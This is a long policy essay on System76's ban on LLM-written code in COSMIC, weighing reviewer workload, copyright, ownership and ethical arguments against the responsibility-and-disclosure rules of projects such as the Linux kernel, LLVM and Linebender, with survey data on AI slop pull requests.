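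A flat ban can keep out work from people who know what they are doing. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is written in Zig, and its developers keep their own modified copy of the language. Willison (2026) recounts that they made compiling with it four times faster but said they didn't plan to offer the change to Zig because of Zig's LLM ban. The example is fairly weak, because a core Zig contributor explained that the project would have rejected the change anyway, since it had implications for the language itself. An early discussion would have established this whether or not AI was involved.

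Defenders of the ban can reply that limits on newcomers also burden the contributors a project most wants to keep. A size cap or a permission rule holds up someone who spent three weekends learning how COSMIC's file manager works and wrote a good feature by hand as much as it holds up someone who typed two sentences into an agent. The Godot team regrets having to add barriers and worries about cutting off its supply of future maintainers.

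Size limits also don't stop people from submitting many small changes. An agent can produce 40 ten-line fixes as easily as one 400-line feature, and a ten-line fix to a desktop environment may still need somebody to plug in a second monitor and try it. Requiring contributors to open an issue first would stop some unwanted features, but a person can have an LLM write a long, persuasive proposal in less time than a maintainer needs to read it. System76 would then need to ban generated text in issues, as it now does for Pop!_OS.

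Godot's decision to do both suggests that its maintainers thought neither measure sufficient. The reply works well for newcomers, at least while most of their LLM-written changes are rejected, but much less well for regular contributors. If a developer with 50 merged pull requests uses an agent, checks the result and can explain it, the reviewers already know that this person's work is usually worth their time. System76 could exempt such people with a threshold as simple as Godot's three merged pull requests. A single rule for everybody avoids complaints about favouritism, but handling those would take little time compared with the hours Soller was worried about.

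## The case for a ban on grounds of copyright and ethics

Some projects ban LLM-written code for reasons beyond protecting their reviewers, and would keep their bans even if the code were always good and took no time to review. Creative Commons, which publishes licences for sharing creative work, refuses generated code partly because of slop. But it says in *Avoiding generative AI development tools* that it would be reluctant to use these tools even if they were helpful, because companies developed them in ways that harmed other people.

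Projects that ban LLM-generated code on copyright or ethical grounds mostly worry that an LLM may copy someone's code, that nobody may own what it writes, or that its makers acted wrongly in building it. Resolving one of these worries often leaves the others in place. For example, if a company trained a model only on code whose authors had consented, most of the worry about copying would go away, but the model's output might still have no owner.

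### Copied code and the contributor's signature

NetBSD's rule on LLMs grew out of an older rule about other people's code. Its commit guidelines require developers who add code they didn't write to check that the licence permits this and that the author wrote all of it without copying from anyone else. The project added its presumption that LLM-generated code is "tainted" in May 2024, according to *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024). A human author can usually explain where a function came from, but an LLM has no dependable record of its sources, so developers can't rely on it for these checks.

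The argument from provenance, meaning where the code came from, goes like this:

1. Companies train LLMs on code under many different licences, and the models sometimes reproduce parts of it without the author's name or licence.
2. A contributor usually can't tell when this has happened.
3. Anyone who signs the DCO certifies that they have the right to submit the code.
4. People shouldn't certify what they have no way of knowing.
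5. Therefore, contributors can't honestly sign the DCO for LLM-generated code, and a project that relies on the DCO should refuse it.

QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer run software made for another, adopted a ban on this basis. In *docs*, the proposed text of that policy, Berrangé went further than the first premise. Because there was no consensus on how the licences of the training code affect a model's output, Berrangé didn't consider it credible for a contributor to claim that the output met the DCO's conditions for code from elsewhere. By this argument, the claim isn't credible even if the model never repeats a line of its training code. Berrangé also gave little weight to assurances from AI vendors, who have an obvious interest in saying there is no problem.

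SDL, a library that many games use for graphics, sound and input, bans AI-generated code because the code's origins are unknown and its terms may conflict with SDL's Zlib licence, which imposes very few conditions. Many companies use SDL in closed-source games and would have a serious problem if somebody added a function under the GPL. SDL still lets people use AI to find bugs, as long as a human writes the fix.

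Haiku, an open source operating system modelled on BeOS, refuses anything with an ambiguous or incompatible licence, which it says includes "most content produced with the use of LLMs". The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. One participant in the Haiku forum thread *Native apps* says the guidelines would not exclude the output of an LLM that provably lacked the copyright problem.

Another post in that thread explains why Haiku worries about copied code even if it is rare. If somebody discovers it after the merge, a developer has to rewrite the affected code and separate it from everything others have since added to the same file. If a contributor pasted a copied function into COSMIC's compositor in January and the team noticed in December, it might have to rework nearly a year of other people's fixes.

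Red Hat, which sells an enterprise version of Linux, accepts in *AI-assisted development and open source* that models can emit substantial excerpts of their training data. But it says that in the substantiated cases involving GitHub Copilot, people had typically coaxed the tool into reproducing known code. Red Hat says it has seen no credible evidence since then that widely used tools systematically reproduce training data. It also acknowledges its own commercial interest in AI.

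In *How to check copyright?*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, stefanha (2025) cites *LiCoEval*, a study that tested 14 LLMs. It found that even for the top-performing models, between 0.88% and 2.01% of the code was strikingly similar to existing open source code. If those rates applied to each function independently, a pull request with 50 generated functions would have a 36% to 64% chance of containing at least one such match, compared with 2% at most for a pull request with a single function.

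These rates may not carry over to COSMIC. The study tested models from 2024 or earlier, and code that connects COSMIC's panel to its settings resembles less public code than a common sorting routine does. Copyright also protects matching code only if it is long and original enough. Given these rates, the provenance argument is reasonably strong for banning large generated features that nobody has compared with existing code, but weak for banning ten-line fixes.

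Other critics accept that copying happens but reject the fourth premise. Red Hat points out that nobody has read the DCO as requiring every line to be the contributor's own creative expression. In its view, the signature means the contributor believes they have the right to submit the code and has taken reasonable care to check. *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the kernel's maintainers likewise let a human sign for AI-assisted code and hold that person responsible for it.

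When Gentoo was considering its ban, Freeman (2024), in *RFC*, called the copyright part redundant because contributors already had to sign the DCO, and saw no difference between pasting blindly from an AI and pasting from a random website. That comparison works for quality but not so well for copyright, because a website often shows an author and a licence that a careful contributor can check. With LLM output, the contributor has to search for a match without knowing whether one exists.

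The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* has the same gap. It says contributors should confirm that they have permission to use any copyrighted material in the output that belongs to someone else, but they first have to notice that it is there. Red Hat's answer is to turn on the features in some coding tools that flag long matches with existing open source code. A contributor who does this and reads the result has really checked. But this wouldn't catch a match with private code, and it doesn't address Berrangé's version of the argument, which only courts or legislators can settle.

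QEMU may relax its ban. In May, Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, proposed doing so, writing that the concern about the DCO was unchanged but that an absolute prohibition had become harder to justify as the tools improved. Contributors would still have to take responsibility for the whole patch under the DCO, according to Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions*. Better models don't change who owns the code in their training data, so if nobody could honestly sign for generated code in 2025, nobody could in 2026 either. But a project now gives up more useful code by refusing it. Bonzini's proposal makes sense if the copyright problem is a risk to weigh against benefits, but not if signing is dishonest.

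### Code that nobody owns

The GPL's condition on modified versions makes it a copyleft licence. mstenta (2026), writing in the chat channel of the farm-management software farmOS, described a problem this creates for GPL projects that accept LLM-generated code:

1. A copyleft licence is enforceable because people who ignore its conditions infringe somebody's copyright.
2. Copyright protects only what a human author has expressed.
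3. When an LLM writes code from a prompt, no human has determined how the code expresses the idea.
4. Therefore, nobody can enforce the GPL on that code, and a project that accepts a lot of it gradually loses the protection of its own licence.

mstenta stressed that this was a legal question and had nothing to do with anti-AI sentiment or the quality of the code.

US law mostly supports the second premise and partly supports the third. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) announced the office's conclusion that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined "sufficient expressive elements". IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the report as saying that, with current generally available technology, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author. A contributor who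 types "add a dark mode switch to the settings" and submits the output unchanged would probably hold no copyright in it.

A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025 that copyright requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had listed a machine as the sole author of a picture in his copyright application, so the court didn't have to decide the question programmers care about, which is how much a person must contribute.

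Most contributions are not so extreme. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains in its summary of the report that copyright still covers the human expression in a partly AI-generated work, and excludes only the portions over which a human had too little control. According to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, a work also keeps its protection if AI was used merely as an aid. A programmer who designs a feature, rewrites half of the generated code and arranges the rest may therefore own much of the result.

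If an LLM wrote one function in COSMIC's file manager and people wrote the rest, a company that copied the whole program into a closed product would still infringe the copyright in the human-written parts. The GPL would therefore protect the program almost as well as if people had written all of it. The company could freely copy the generated function, but it would gain very little.

Red Hat adds that source files have always mixed protected and unprotected material, because copyright doesn't cover purely functional code. It says open source licences apply only to the protected parts. It sees a harder case when an LLM has generated an entire file or repository, since a copyright notice may be inappropriate until people have added enough work of their own. The ownership argument is therefore weak for a project with occasional generated code but serious for one that agents write almost entirely.

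Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software and enforces the GPL, also partly disputes the first premise in its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*. It says that when a contributor uses an LLM to change a copyleft project, both copyright and the licence's contractual terms require the change to carry the project's licence. If the GPL also binds people as a contract, it may retain some force where copyright does not apply. The Conservancy tells developers not to conclude too quickly that LLMs ruin copyleft, since many of the legal questions remain open.

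### Objections to how companies build LLMs

The Linux distributions Gentoo, elementary OS and aerynOS combine legal reasons with ethical ones. In February 2024, Górny proposed Gentoo's ban in *RFC*, complaining that AI companies cared about neither copyright nor people, wasted huge amounts of energy, and gave employers an excuse for layoffs. Górny later reported that the Gentoo Council approved the ban unanimously that April. elementary's *Generative AI Policy* lists intellectual property theft, environmental damage, harm to marginalised groups, and the devaluing of labour to concentrate power among billionaires. aerynOS objects to how companies gather training data and to the electricity and water LLMs use, according to Borisov's *AerynOS Blocks LLM Use, Citing Ethical Training Data and Environmental Costs*.

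These complaints differ, but they support a ban in much the same way:

1. Companies build and run LLMs in ways that wrong people or damage the environment.
2. A project that accepts LLM-generated contributions benefits from this and encourages more of it.
3. A project should avoid doing so if it can manage without.
4. Therefore, it should refuse LLM-generated contributions.

Open source licences let anyone use the code, but authors asked for something in return, such as credit or the sharing of modified versions. The complaint about training data is that companies sell access to models without meeting those conditions. Red Hat replies that models normally generate novel text and don't reproduce their training data. This is a decent answer to the worry about copying, but it does little to answer an author who objects to the training itself, whether or not any of the code reappears.

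The energy argument is harder to assess because the policies of elementary OS and aerynOS give no figures. One project's ban will hardly change how many data centres companies build. PulkoMandy, a Haiku developer, accepts this in *What are the AI usage guidelines for core OS contributions?* but sees value in showing that people can build software without LLMs, just as PulkoMandy travels by bike and train to show that people can live normally without a car. PulkoMandy also says that bots collecting training data put a heavy load on Haiku's servers, which raises the project's bills and takes time away from writing code.

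Another participant in the thread replied that LLMs could also reduce waste. Few people know how to program old hardware, and an LLM that helped get a modern operating system running on old PowerPC Macs might keep some of them out of the dump. PulkoMandy was unconvinced, because such machines do very little computing for the power they use.

A ban on generated content is a poor way to avoid supporting AI companies, because someone who consults a chatbot all day and then writes the code by hand has still paid the AI company and used the electricity. Gentoo's wider ban on AI assistance fits the ethical argument better, but it is much harder to follow now that search results and documentation often include AI-written text.

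Freeman advised Gentoo against taking a position at all. Even if 90% of contributors agree with each stand, a project that drives away the other 10% every time will eventually have few people left. At that rate, it would lose more than half of them after seven rounds. In Haiku, PulkoMandy and others wanted the reasons for the project's rule to include climate impact, badly paid data workers and dependence on closed subscription tools, but some developers argued successfully that these things were acceptable or didn't matter, and only copyright got a consensus.

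The ethical argument is the most durable of the three, since it would still apply if the code improved and the courts ruled favourably. But it mainly persuades people who already share its values. Creative Commons and elementary OS can reasonably act on their values, just as a volunteer can decline to work for a company they dislike. A project whose contributors disagree about those values has much less reason to adopt a ban on these grounds.

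### How much of this is System76's view

Copyright was among the concerns about LLM-written code in August 2026, but every reason OpenNET lists for the October ban is about the reviewers' workload. Soller called the workload the main reason, so there may have been others.

System76's actions also suggest that copyright and ethics weren't its main reasons for the ban. If it thought nobody could honestly sign the DCO for generated code, it would have had to refuse such code from the start, and it would now have a reason to look for generated code it merged under the disclosure rule. Neither Linuxiac nor OpenNET mentions such a search. The exception for cosmic-flatpak also fits these arguments badly, because an applet can contain copied code, and an AI company can profit from it, regardless of who maintains it. System76 probably still cares about copyright, since it kept the DCO in the template,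 but it hasn't made the legal or ethical case for its ban.

### COSMIC's licences and the code underneath

COSMIC has some reason to adopt the copyright arguments, especially for its libraries. If an LLM reproduced a function from another GPLv3 program in COSMIC's file manager, which is also under the GPLv3, System76 could keep the function by restoring the author's notices. It couldn't keep the function in one of COSMIC's MPL-2.0 libraries, because only the function's owner can offer it on the MPL's looser terms. A company that had built a closed application on that library would be shipping GPL code without knowing it. Copied private code would be a problem in both the file manager and the libraries. The Conservancy says that people who release software without copyleft have more to worry about when they use LLMs, and it recommends copyleft as the safest choice. By that standard, the MPL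 falls between the GPL and licenses without copyleft.

The ownership argument also affects the libraries, which use the MPL, more than the programs under the GPLv3. The MPL protects each file separately, so a company might be able to take a file that an LLM generated entirely, improve it and keep the improvements secret. Under the GPLv3, a company that used more than the generated file would still have to share the source of the whole modified program.

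System76's ban doesn't cover the outside software COSMIC depends on, such as the Linux kernel. Gloor says systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux distributions, has no ban on LLMs. Górny limited the Gentoo proposal to Gentoo's own content, saying the project couldn't do much about software from elsewhere.

For copyright, COSMIC's outside libraries matter most. Rust normally compiles libraries into the program that uses them, so if one contains copied code, System76 distributes that code just as it would if a contributor had pasted it into COSMIC. Under US law, a distributor can infringe copyright without knowing about the copying. System76 could reduce this risk by checking a library's AI policy before adopting it, but neither COSMIC's template nor the Pop!_OS rule requires that.

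## The case for allowing AI under a responsible human author

System76 could have kept accepting LLM-written code and refused only the bad pull requests. Many projects do this. They judge each change on its merits, hold the submitter responsible for it, and ask about LLM use mainly so that reviewers know what to look for.

### The change and the person behind it

Two people could fix the same crash in COSMIC's panel with the same 20 lines of code. One types the lines, while the other has an agent write them, then reads them, tries them with a second monitor and can explain each one. Reviewers have the same work either way and users get the same panel, but COSMIC's rule allows only the first fix.

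KDE developers raised this objection in a 2025 thread, *Disallow or discourage use of "AI" tools (Christoph Cullmann)*, in which Jin Liu defended Copilot. One participant called AI "at best a proxy" for KDE's concerns, such as licensing problems, poor quality and wasted time, and suggested banning those directly. A ban on the tool could drive away valued contributors like Liu without doing KDE much good.

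Nate Graham (2025), another KDE developer, wrote in the same thread that obviously AI-generated work was bad and a waste of time. If somebody had adapted the output so skilfully that Graham couldn't tell, "the result was fine and no policy could prevent this". This is a convincing response to concerns about quality, but not to copyright or ethical objections, since copied code can look good too.

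As more programmers work with agents, a ban on generated code will also require more of them to give up their normal way of working in order to contribute. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) cites estimates that coding agents were used in close to 30% of GitHub projects by early 2026, and in 76% of new ones.

Saunders (2026) writes in *Updated (and more restrictive) policy for LLM usage in LibreOffice development* that LibreOffice, the free office suite, doesn't want to reject valuable code just because somebody used an LLM at some point. Saunders adds that the project couldn't avoid AI's influence anyway, because the libraries and even the compilers it depends on include AI-assisted code. COSMIC is in the same position because it is written in Rust, whose standard compiler relies on LLVM, a large collection of compiler tools whose developers accept AI-assisted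 changes. But this dependence is a weak argument against a ban meant to save reviewing time, because System76 doesn't have to review changes to LLVM.

### Who answers for the code

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify the DCO. The human submitter has to review all the generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, sign it and take full responsibility for it.

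The kernel's rules are unusually detailed about bugs that an AI assistant finds. Unless the bug is trivial, the assistant should try to write a reproducer, a small program or procedure that triggers the bug, and stop if the bug isn't real. It then has to write a fix, build it and check that it works. It must disclose in the report anything it couldn't test. The assistant may not send anything itself.

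These steps move work from the maintainer back to the person using the agent. According to the document, many unverified reports are invalid and take up too much of maintainers' time. Pop!_OS requires people to restate an agent's analysis in their own words. Someone who finds a security flaw with an agent but can't do that could still report it to the kernel, provided they review the result and either include a reproducer or say that they don't have one.

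LLVM requires a "human in the loop". Contributors must review everything an LLM wrote for them before asking anyone else to look at it, and they must be able to answer questions about it. Newcomers should start with small changes they fully understand. Under LLVM's "golden rule", the project should gain more from a contribution than its reviewers spend on it. LLVM calls unreviewed LLM output "extractive" because the sender gets design and code review from the maintainers and gives little in return.

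If a maintainer thinks a pull request breaks the policy, they paste in a standard reply asking the contributor to explain why it is worth reviewing. They can also label it "extractive" so that other reviewers give it low priority. If the contributor doesn't improve the pull request, moderators can lock the conversation. Maintainers don't have to prove that an LLM wrote anything, because the policy lets them judge the value of a contribution.

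Linebender, a group of Rust graphics projects, has a rule of thumb that nobody should ask others to read text that took less time to create than to read. Taken literally, the rule would exclude nearly everything an AI agent writes, so the time a contributor spends checking the output presumably counts toward creating it. Linebender expects contributors to review their own pull requests first, with as much effort as they would spend reviewing a person's code.

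### What contributors have to disclose

The kernel's AI rules shipped with Linux 7.0 and called for an "Assisted-by" tag on patches that had AI help, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. The tag originally named the tool and the model version. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM" in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, arguing that the product names gave proprietary software companies free advertising and were of little or no use to reviewers.

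Some kernel developers wanted to drop the LLM attribution requirement. Koolstra (2026), in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, quotes Jeff Layton's complaint that not everyone followed it. In the same thread, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior maintainers, replied that the tag had to stay, whatever its contents, because it showed that a patch needed a different kind of evaluation. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, pointed out in the discussion of Brauner's patch that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches. A disclosure rule evidently depends on maintainers keeping the tags as well as on contributors adding them.

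The current text of *AI Coding Assistants* doesn't mention the tag and refers readers elsewhere for guidance on generated content. The kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* apply when a tool, rather than someone who signed off on the contribution, created "a meaningful amount of content", such as when a chatbot writes a new function to sort list entries.

LLVM asks contributors to label "substantial" generated content to help reviewers, not to record which parts of LLVM a machine wrote. Contributors have to guess what counts as "meaningful" or "substantial." Linebender's rule is more precise. Contributors may let Copilot finish a single line or a small block of routine code without disclosing it. If a suggestion contains more than one semicolon, which in Rust usually means more than one statement, they should treat it as LLM code and disclose it. Hora and colleagues report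 that Godot, whose rules also depend on whether code is "substantial," presumes that anything under 15 lines is trivial unless someone shows otherwise.

Linebender asks contributors to disclose code that follows an LLM's outline or design, even if they typed it themselves, and code they copied from a chatbot and then adjusted. Its reason is that people overestimate how well they understand code when an agent took most of the initiative. This is a significant admission from a project that allows AI, because the case for a responsible author depends on the author understanding the code. Linebender also asks people not to declare a pull request free of AI content, because it considers such declarations redundant and unverifiable.

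### What these projects still forbid

All three projects reject contributors who give an agent a short prompt and submit whatever it produces. LLVM bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, including tools that post review comments nobody has checked. Linebender refuses pull requests generated entirely by an LLM. The kernel requires a human to review and sign every patch.

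Their rules on prose vary more. Linebender refuses AI-generated descriptions and discourages people from posting AI-written analyses in discussions, even ones they have checked. LLVM strongly recommends that contributors write their own descriptions but only requires them to read and review any text an LLM produces.

LLVM also forbids using AI on issues labelled "good first issue", which are easy, non-urgent tasks that maintainers set aside so newcomers can learn the code. This is a good answer to Cro's argument that reviewing is an investment in people, because it protects that learning without banning AI elsewhere. But it works only if newcomers follow the rule, and someone who wants a quick merge has a reason to break it.

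### The six cases under these rules

Five of the six cases that COSMIC's wording raises would come out differently if COSMIC copied these projects.

| Situation | COSMIC's rule, read literally | A responsibility rule |
|---|---|---|
| A contributor pastes in a chatbot's function, having read and tested it | No | Yes, with disclosure |
| An LLM completes a single line | No | Yes, usually without disclosure |
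| A chatbot translates a description the contributor wrote | No | Yes |
| An LLM finds a bug and a person fixes it by hand | Yes | Yes |
| An LLM writes an automated test | No | Yes, usually with disclosure |
| A System76 employee uses an agent | No | Yes, on the same terms as anyone else |

LLVM and Linebender both explicitly accept translation tools, but disclosure rules vary between projects. When an LLM finds a bug, the kernel's policy is that the contributor should credit the tool in the change's description, while Linebender accepts debugging with an LLM without disclosure. Linebender does require contributors to disclose LLM-written tests, which it treats like any other generated content.

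COSMIC's wording leaves open whether a contributor may study a function written by a chatbot and rewrite it from memory. Under Linebender's disclosure rule, a contributor should probably mention the chatbot, because the code would be a direct result of the LLM's output, but they wouldn't have to decide whether they had learned from the model or copied it. An unclear boundary matters less under a disclosure rule, since the worst outcome for an honest contributor is an unnecessary sentence in the pull request description. Under a ban, they can't tell whether they may submit the work at all.

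### How common such rules are

Two surveys suggest that most popular projects with an AI policy allow AI. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) started with the 1,000 GitHub repositories that had the most stars, which are users' public bookmarks. They kept active projects with at least 100 commits (recorded changes) and found 118 policies in contribution guidelines and dedicated AI policy files. Of these, 78% allowed AI (51% welcomed it and 27% permitted it without encouraging it), and 22% discouraged it.

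The second survey, by Hora and colleagues, extends the first. They searched the top 2,000 repositories, also searched the files that projects write to instruct coding agents, and found 245 repositories with policies. They added 36 well-known projects and organisations by hand, including the Linux kernel, LLVM and Zig, for a total of 281 policies. The three researchers read the policies and classified them. When two of them independently classified the same 30, they agreed on 90% of the labels.

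They found that 83.3% of the policies permitted or encouraged AI in code and 14.9% forbade it. Permission usually came with conditions. Of all the policies, 67.3% required a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code, and 48.8% required disclosure. Projects were much less tolerant of AI in comments and discussions, where 13.9% of the policies explicitly permitted it and 27.8% forbade it.

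Hora and colleagues compare the 78% with the 83.3% and see no early sign of a move towards restriction. The comparison is weak because the second survey used a different sample and different categories. A project that writes instructions for coding agents probably has some use for them, so searching those files may have turned up a larger share of permissive policies. The first survey also counted discouragement, such as Mastodon's statement that it generally doesn't encourage AI-assisted contributions, whereas the second counted prohibition. That difference could explain some of the drop from 22% to 14.9%.

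The percentages also cover only the policies the researchers found, which came from about one in eight of the 2,000 repositories. The other projects may accept AI, reject it case by case or never have discussed it. Both samples favour very popular projects on GitHub, so they are less informative about small projects or those that, like KDE, host their code on their own site.

Even a perfect count of projects' policies wouldn't show which rule works. Neither survey measured how long reviewers spent on each pull request, how much good code the projects merged or how many newcomers stayed. A project with a permissive policy might be run by a company with plenty of paid reviewers, or might not have had much AI slop yet. The photo manager immich, which is popular enough to appear in the first survey, asks people not to open LLM-generated pull requests because they need so much back-and-forth.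 That reason is close to System76's, and the fact that most other projects chose differently doesn't weaken it.

Many projects are also still changing their AI policies. Hora and colleagues followed 92 dedicated policy files, 84 of which dated from 2026, and found that maintainers had already revised about half of them. LibreOffice tightened its policy in late November.

### KDE's attempt to write a policy

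KDE already had a rule based on responsibility. In November 2025, a developer proposed in *Super Simple AI Policy proposal* that contributors should always be responsible for their changes, wherever the code came from. In March, Lahtinen (2026) reported in the same thread that KDE's wiki had a page of guidelines. Lahtinen was slightly surprised that the page was there, since it was meant as a draft.

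The guidelines didn't stop the slop, and Graham describes what followed in *KDE and AI, and you, and me* (2026). In late summer, a developer asked on a mailing list how KDE should handle the flood of AI-generated merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests. Everyone agreed they didn't want them, and several people wished for an official policy so that each maintainer didn't have to work out a response alone. Graham drafted guidelines that let maintainers ignore or close such requests. People generally liked the draft, but Graham was busy and didn't take it further.

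On 20 September 2026, KDE's annual conference, Akademy, included a talk about an "AI-native" KDE, *What would it take?* (Brucherseifer and Mühlig, 2026). The speakers proposed that KDE's desktop should assemble itself for each user from an encrypted model of that person, owned by the user. Their proposal was about what the desktop might do for its users, not who might write its code. People online were angry about the talk before it took place, and Graham heard that the audience received it coolly. Graham adds that the speakers had been important to KDE in past decades but had contributed little recently, and that their idea didn't reflect KDE's direction.

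The next day, after a workshop on the subject, Graham posted a second draft on KDE's code-hosting site. Mills (2026), in *KDE AI Policy Thread Locked After Outsiders Banned*, reports that the draft would have allowed AI-generated code if the contributor fully understood it and nobody could distinguish it from a person's work, but would have banned AI-generated text in merge requests, commit messages and replies to reviewers. The draft is fairly close to Linebender's policy, but stricter in requiring that code be indistinguishable from human work.

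KDE contributors began discussing the draft, but two people none of them knew started fighting about the morality of AI. One exposed the other's offensive posts on Twitter. Moderators restricted comments to KDE developers and eventually banned both. Someone else created a petition called "KDE for People", which, according to Mills, demanded a complete ban on generative AI in KDE's code, artwork, documentation and translations. By 23 September, KDE had removed the draft and hidden the discussion.

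Graham concluded that people who disapproved of LLMs, mostly from outside KDE, had derailed an attempt to restrict LLMs. Graham recognised only one KDE contributor among the petition's signatories. This is one participant's account, and Graham later softened parts of it, withdrawing the word "doxxed" and the charge that the petition was an attempt to "brigade" KDE. But the order of events supports the main point, because the existing guidelines were looser than the draft that disappeared. KDE doesn't appear to have adopted a new policy since.

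The dispute shows that detailed compromises are hard to negotiate. A project that wants to allow AI under conditions has to agree on each condition, and people who object to AI on principle have no reason to help with the wording. System76 didn't have this problem because a company can just change its template. It could have adopted a policy like Linebender's just as quickly.

### Taking ideas instead of code

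If an agent can write a feature in minutes, an outsider's generated code may be worth little more than the request that produced it. Some projects could then accept only ideas from outsiders and let maintainers run their own agents to write the code.

Suppose a user wants COSMIC's panel to show how long the battery will last. Usually, the user has an agent write 300 lines and sends them to System76, where a reviewer has to work out what the agent did and why. If the user sends a three-sentence request instead, a System76 engineer can give it to an agent along with the team's conventions, stop the agent when it goes wrong and discard a bad result. The engineer still has to read the final code, but doesn't have to spend a week exchanging comments with a stranger who passes them on to a model.

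PocketBase, a program that provides databases for small applications, temporarily limits pull requests to existing collaborators because of "LLM spam", according to a policy quoted by Hora and colleagues. Everyone else should open an issue or a discussion with a link to their own copy of the code. The maintainers can then look at the code if they want to, without a pull request waiting for a decision. In April 2026, developers of the mapping program QGIS discussed a milder version that would have banned AI-based contributions only from people outside the core team (*Floating an idea*, 2026).

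This approach works well for features that are easy to describe but tedious to write, and less well for difficult bugs. If a crash happens only on one model of laptop, a contributor who owns that model may have spent days finding the cause, and their fix is the best record of what they learned. A maintainer who takes only the idea then has to repeat part of that work without having the laptop.

If System76 accepted only ideas, it would also cut off the supply of future maintainers more completely than the ban does. Under the ban, a newcomer to COSMIC can still write a fix by hand, get it reviewed and come back with another. Without that, newcomers would have nothing to practise on, and the company would have to hire everyone who learned the code. Saunders notes that some projects have already become "invite-only" while they work out what to do about LLMs, and hopes LibreOffice never has to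 do the same.

### Somebody still has to read it

Defenders of bans can accept almost all of this argument and still object that holding authors responsible doesn't save reviewers any time. Reviewers can usually check whether a contributor understands the code only by doing the work the ban was supposed to prevent. Linebender says that LLMs are good at mimicking contributors who made a real effort, so maintainers feel pressured to give submitters the benefit of the doubt and more feedback than they have earned.

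Responsibility is also hard to enforce after the merge. A contributor can promise to answer for a new feature in COSMIC's file manager and then lose interest, change jobs or stop reading email. System76 can't make a volunteer return when the feature breaks a year later, so its own team has to fix it. This is also true of handwritten code, but people who spend weeks on a feature are probably more likely to stay around than people who spend ten minutes.

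Supporters of responsibility rules answer that maintainers don't have to read everything closely. LLVM's maintainers can send the standard reply as soon as a change looks too large for its value. Closing pull requests with little or no review was the most common countermeasure to AI slop in the second survey, with 91 instances. This saves time, but somebody still has to open each pull request and judge it.

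QGIS shows how developers can lose patience with AI submissions. In June, they were discussing a rule that would make the human author responsible for every line and discourage wordy LLM output (*Tightening AI submission policy?*, 2026). By the autumn, nyalldawson was proposing to replace the project's policy with a strict "NOT ALLOWED" (*Add QEP428*, 2026). This was only a proposal, and one developer's frustration doesn't prove that the milder approach had failed, but people who had considered that approach closely were no longer sure it was enough.

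COSMIC's own experience is more direct evidence. Its earlier rule required contributors to disclose AI use and understand their code, but it hadn't kept the review work manageable. This counts against relying on disclosure and a promise of understanding, but less against LLVM's fuller set of rules. Neither Linuxiac nor OpenNET reports that System76 tried reserving easy issues for people learning the code, marking pull requests that take a lot of work to review as low priority, or making contributors justify large changes before review.

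## Whether LLM-written pull requests are worth reviewing

Soller gave no counts to support the claim that reviewers accepted few of the LLM-written pull requests from first-time contributors. Researchers have measured acceptance rates in other projects, but their results seem to conflict. Maintainers reject nearly all the pull requests they call slop but merge most of those written by coding agents. At one company, AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, and developers did not revert a larger share of pull requests than before.

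### What maintainers call slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, in the title or with a label such as "ai-spam". After discarding false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from July 2024 to July 2026, of which maintainers had merged 11. For comparison, the researchers cite a 2014 study in which maintainers merged about 85% of ordinary pull requests.

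The very low merge rate doesn't show that LLM-written code is bad, because maintainers mostly use the word "slop" for pull requests they are rejecting. In 141 cases they cited the project's AI policy, and in 117 they said only that the pull request looked AI-generated. Other reasons would also have justified rejecting handwritten code. Maintainers called 92 changes pointless, and found that 76 duplicated another open pull request and 64 didn't fix the problem. In 439 cases they gave no reason.

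Maintainers marked 62 of the pull requests opened in January 2026 as slop, and 342 of those opened in May. The counts for June and July were close to May's. But only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any pull requests marked as slop, and two of them, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, had 42% of the total. Raskin and colleagues treat their count as a minimum, since many projects may reject slop without calling it that. Some of the growth may also come from the word becoming more common.

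The median of these pull requests changed 37 lines in two files, and two-thirds linked to an issue. Either a size cap or a rule requiring a linked issue would have let most of them through. Requiring maintainers to agree to the change first might have worked better, because anyone can link to an issue that is still under discussion or that someone else is already fixing.

The median pull request that maintainers closed without merging stayed open for about six hours, though that doesn't measure how long anyone worked on it. The median pull request labeled slop drew one comment, so many probably took a few minutes to review, much less than the half-hour assumed in the hypothetical review-hours example. But the plausible pull requests that take longest to reject may never be labeled slop.

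### People who contribute once

For *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), Afroz, Miller and colleagues collected 1.2 million pull requests opened in 294 popular repositories between 2023 and 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the first two years, used it to project what 2025 would have looked like if nothing had changed, and compared that projection with the actual data.

People who contributed only once to a repository opened 5.8% more pull requests than projected, and the share that maintainers merged was 18% lower in relative terms, or about nine percentage points. This implies that the share dropped from roughly 50% to roughly 40%. Together, these changes mean that one-time contributors produced about a quarter more unmerged pull requests than the earlier trend predicted.

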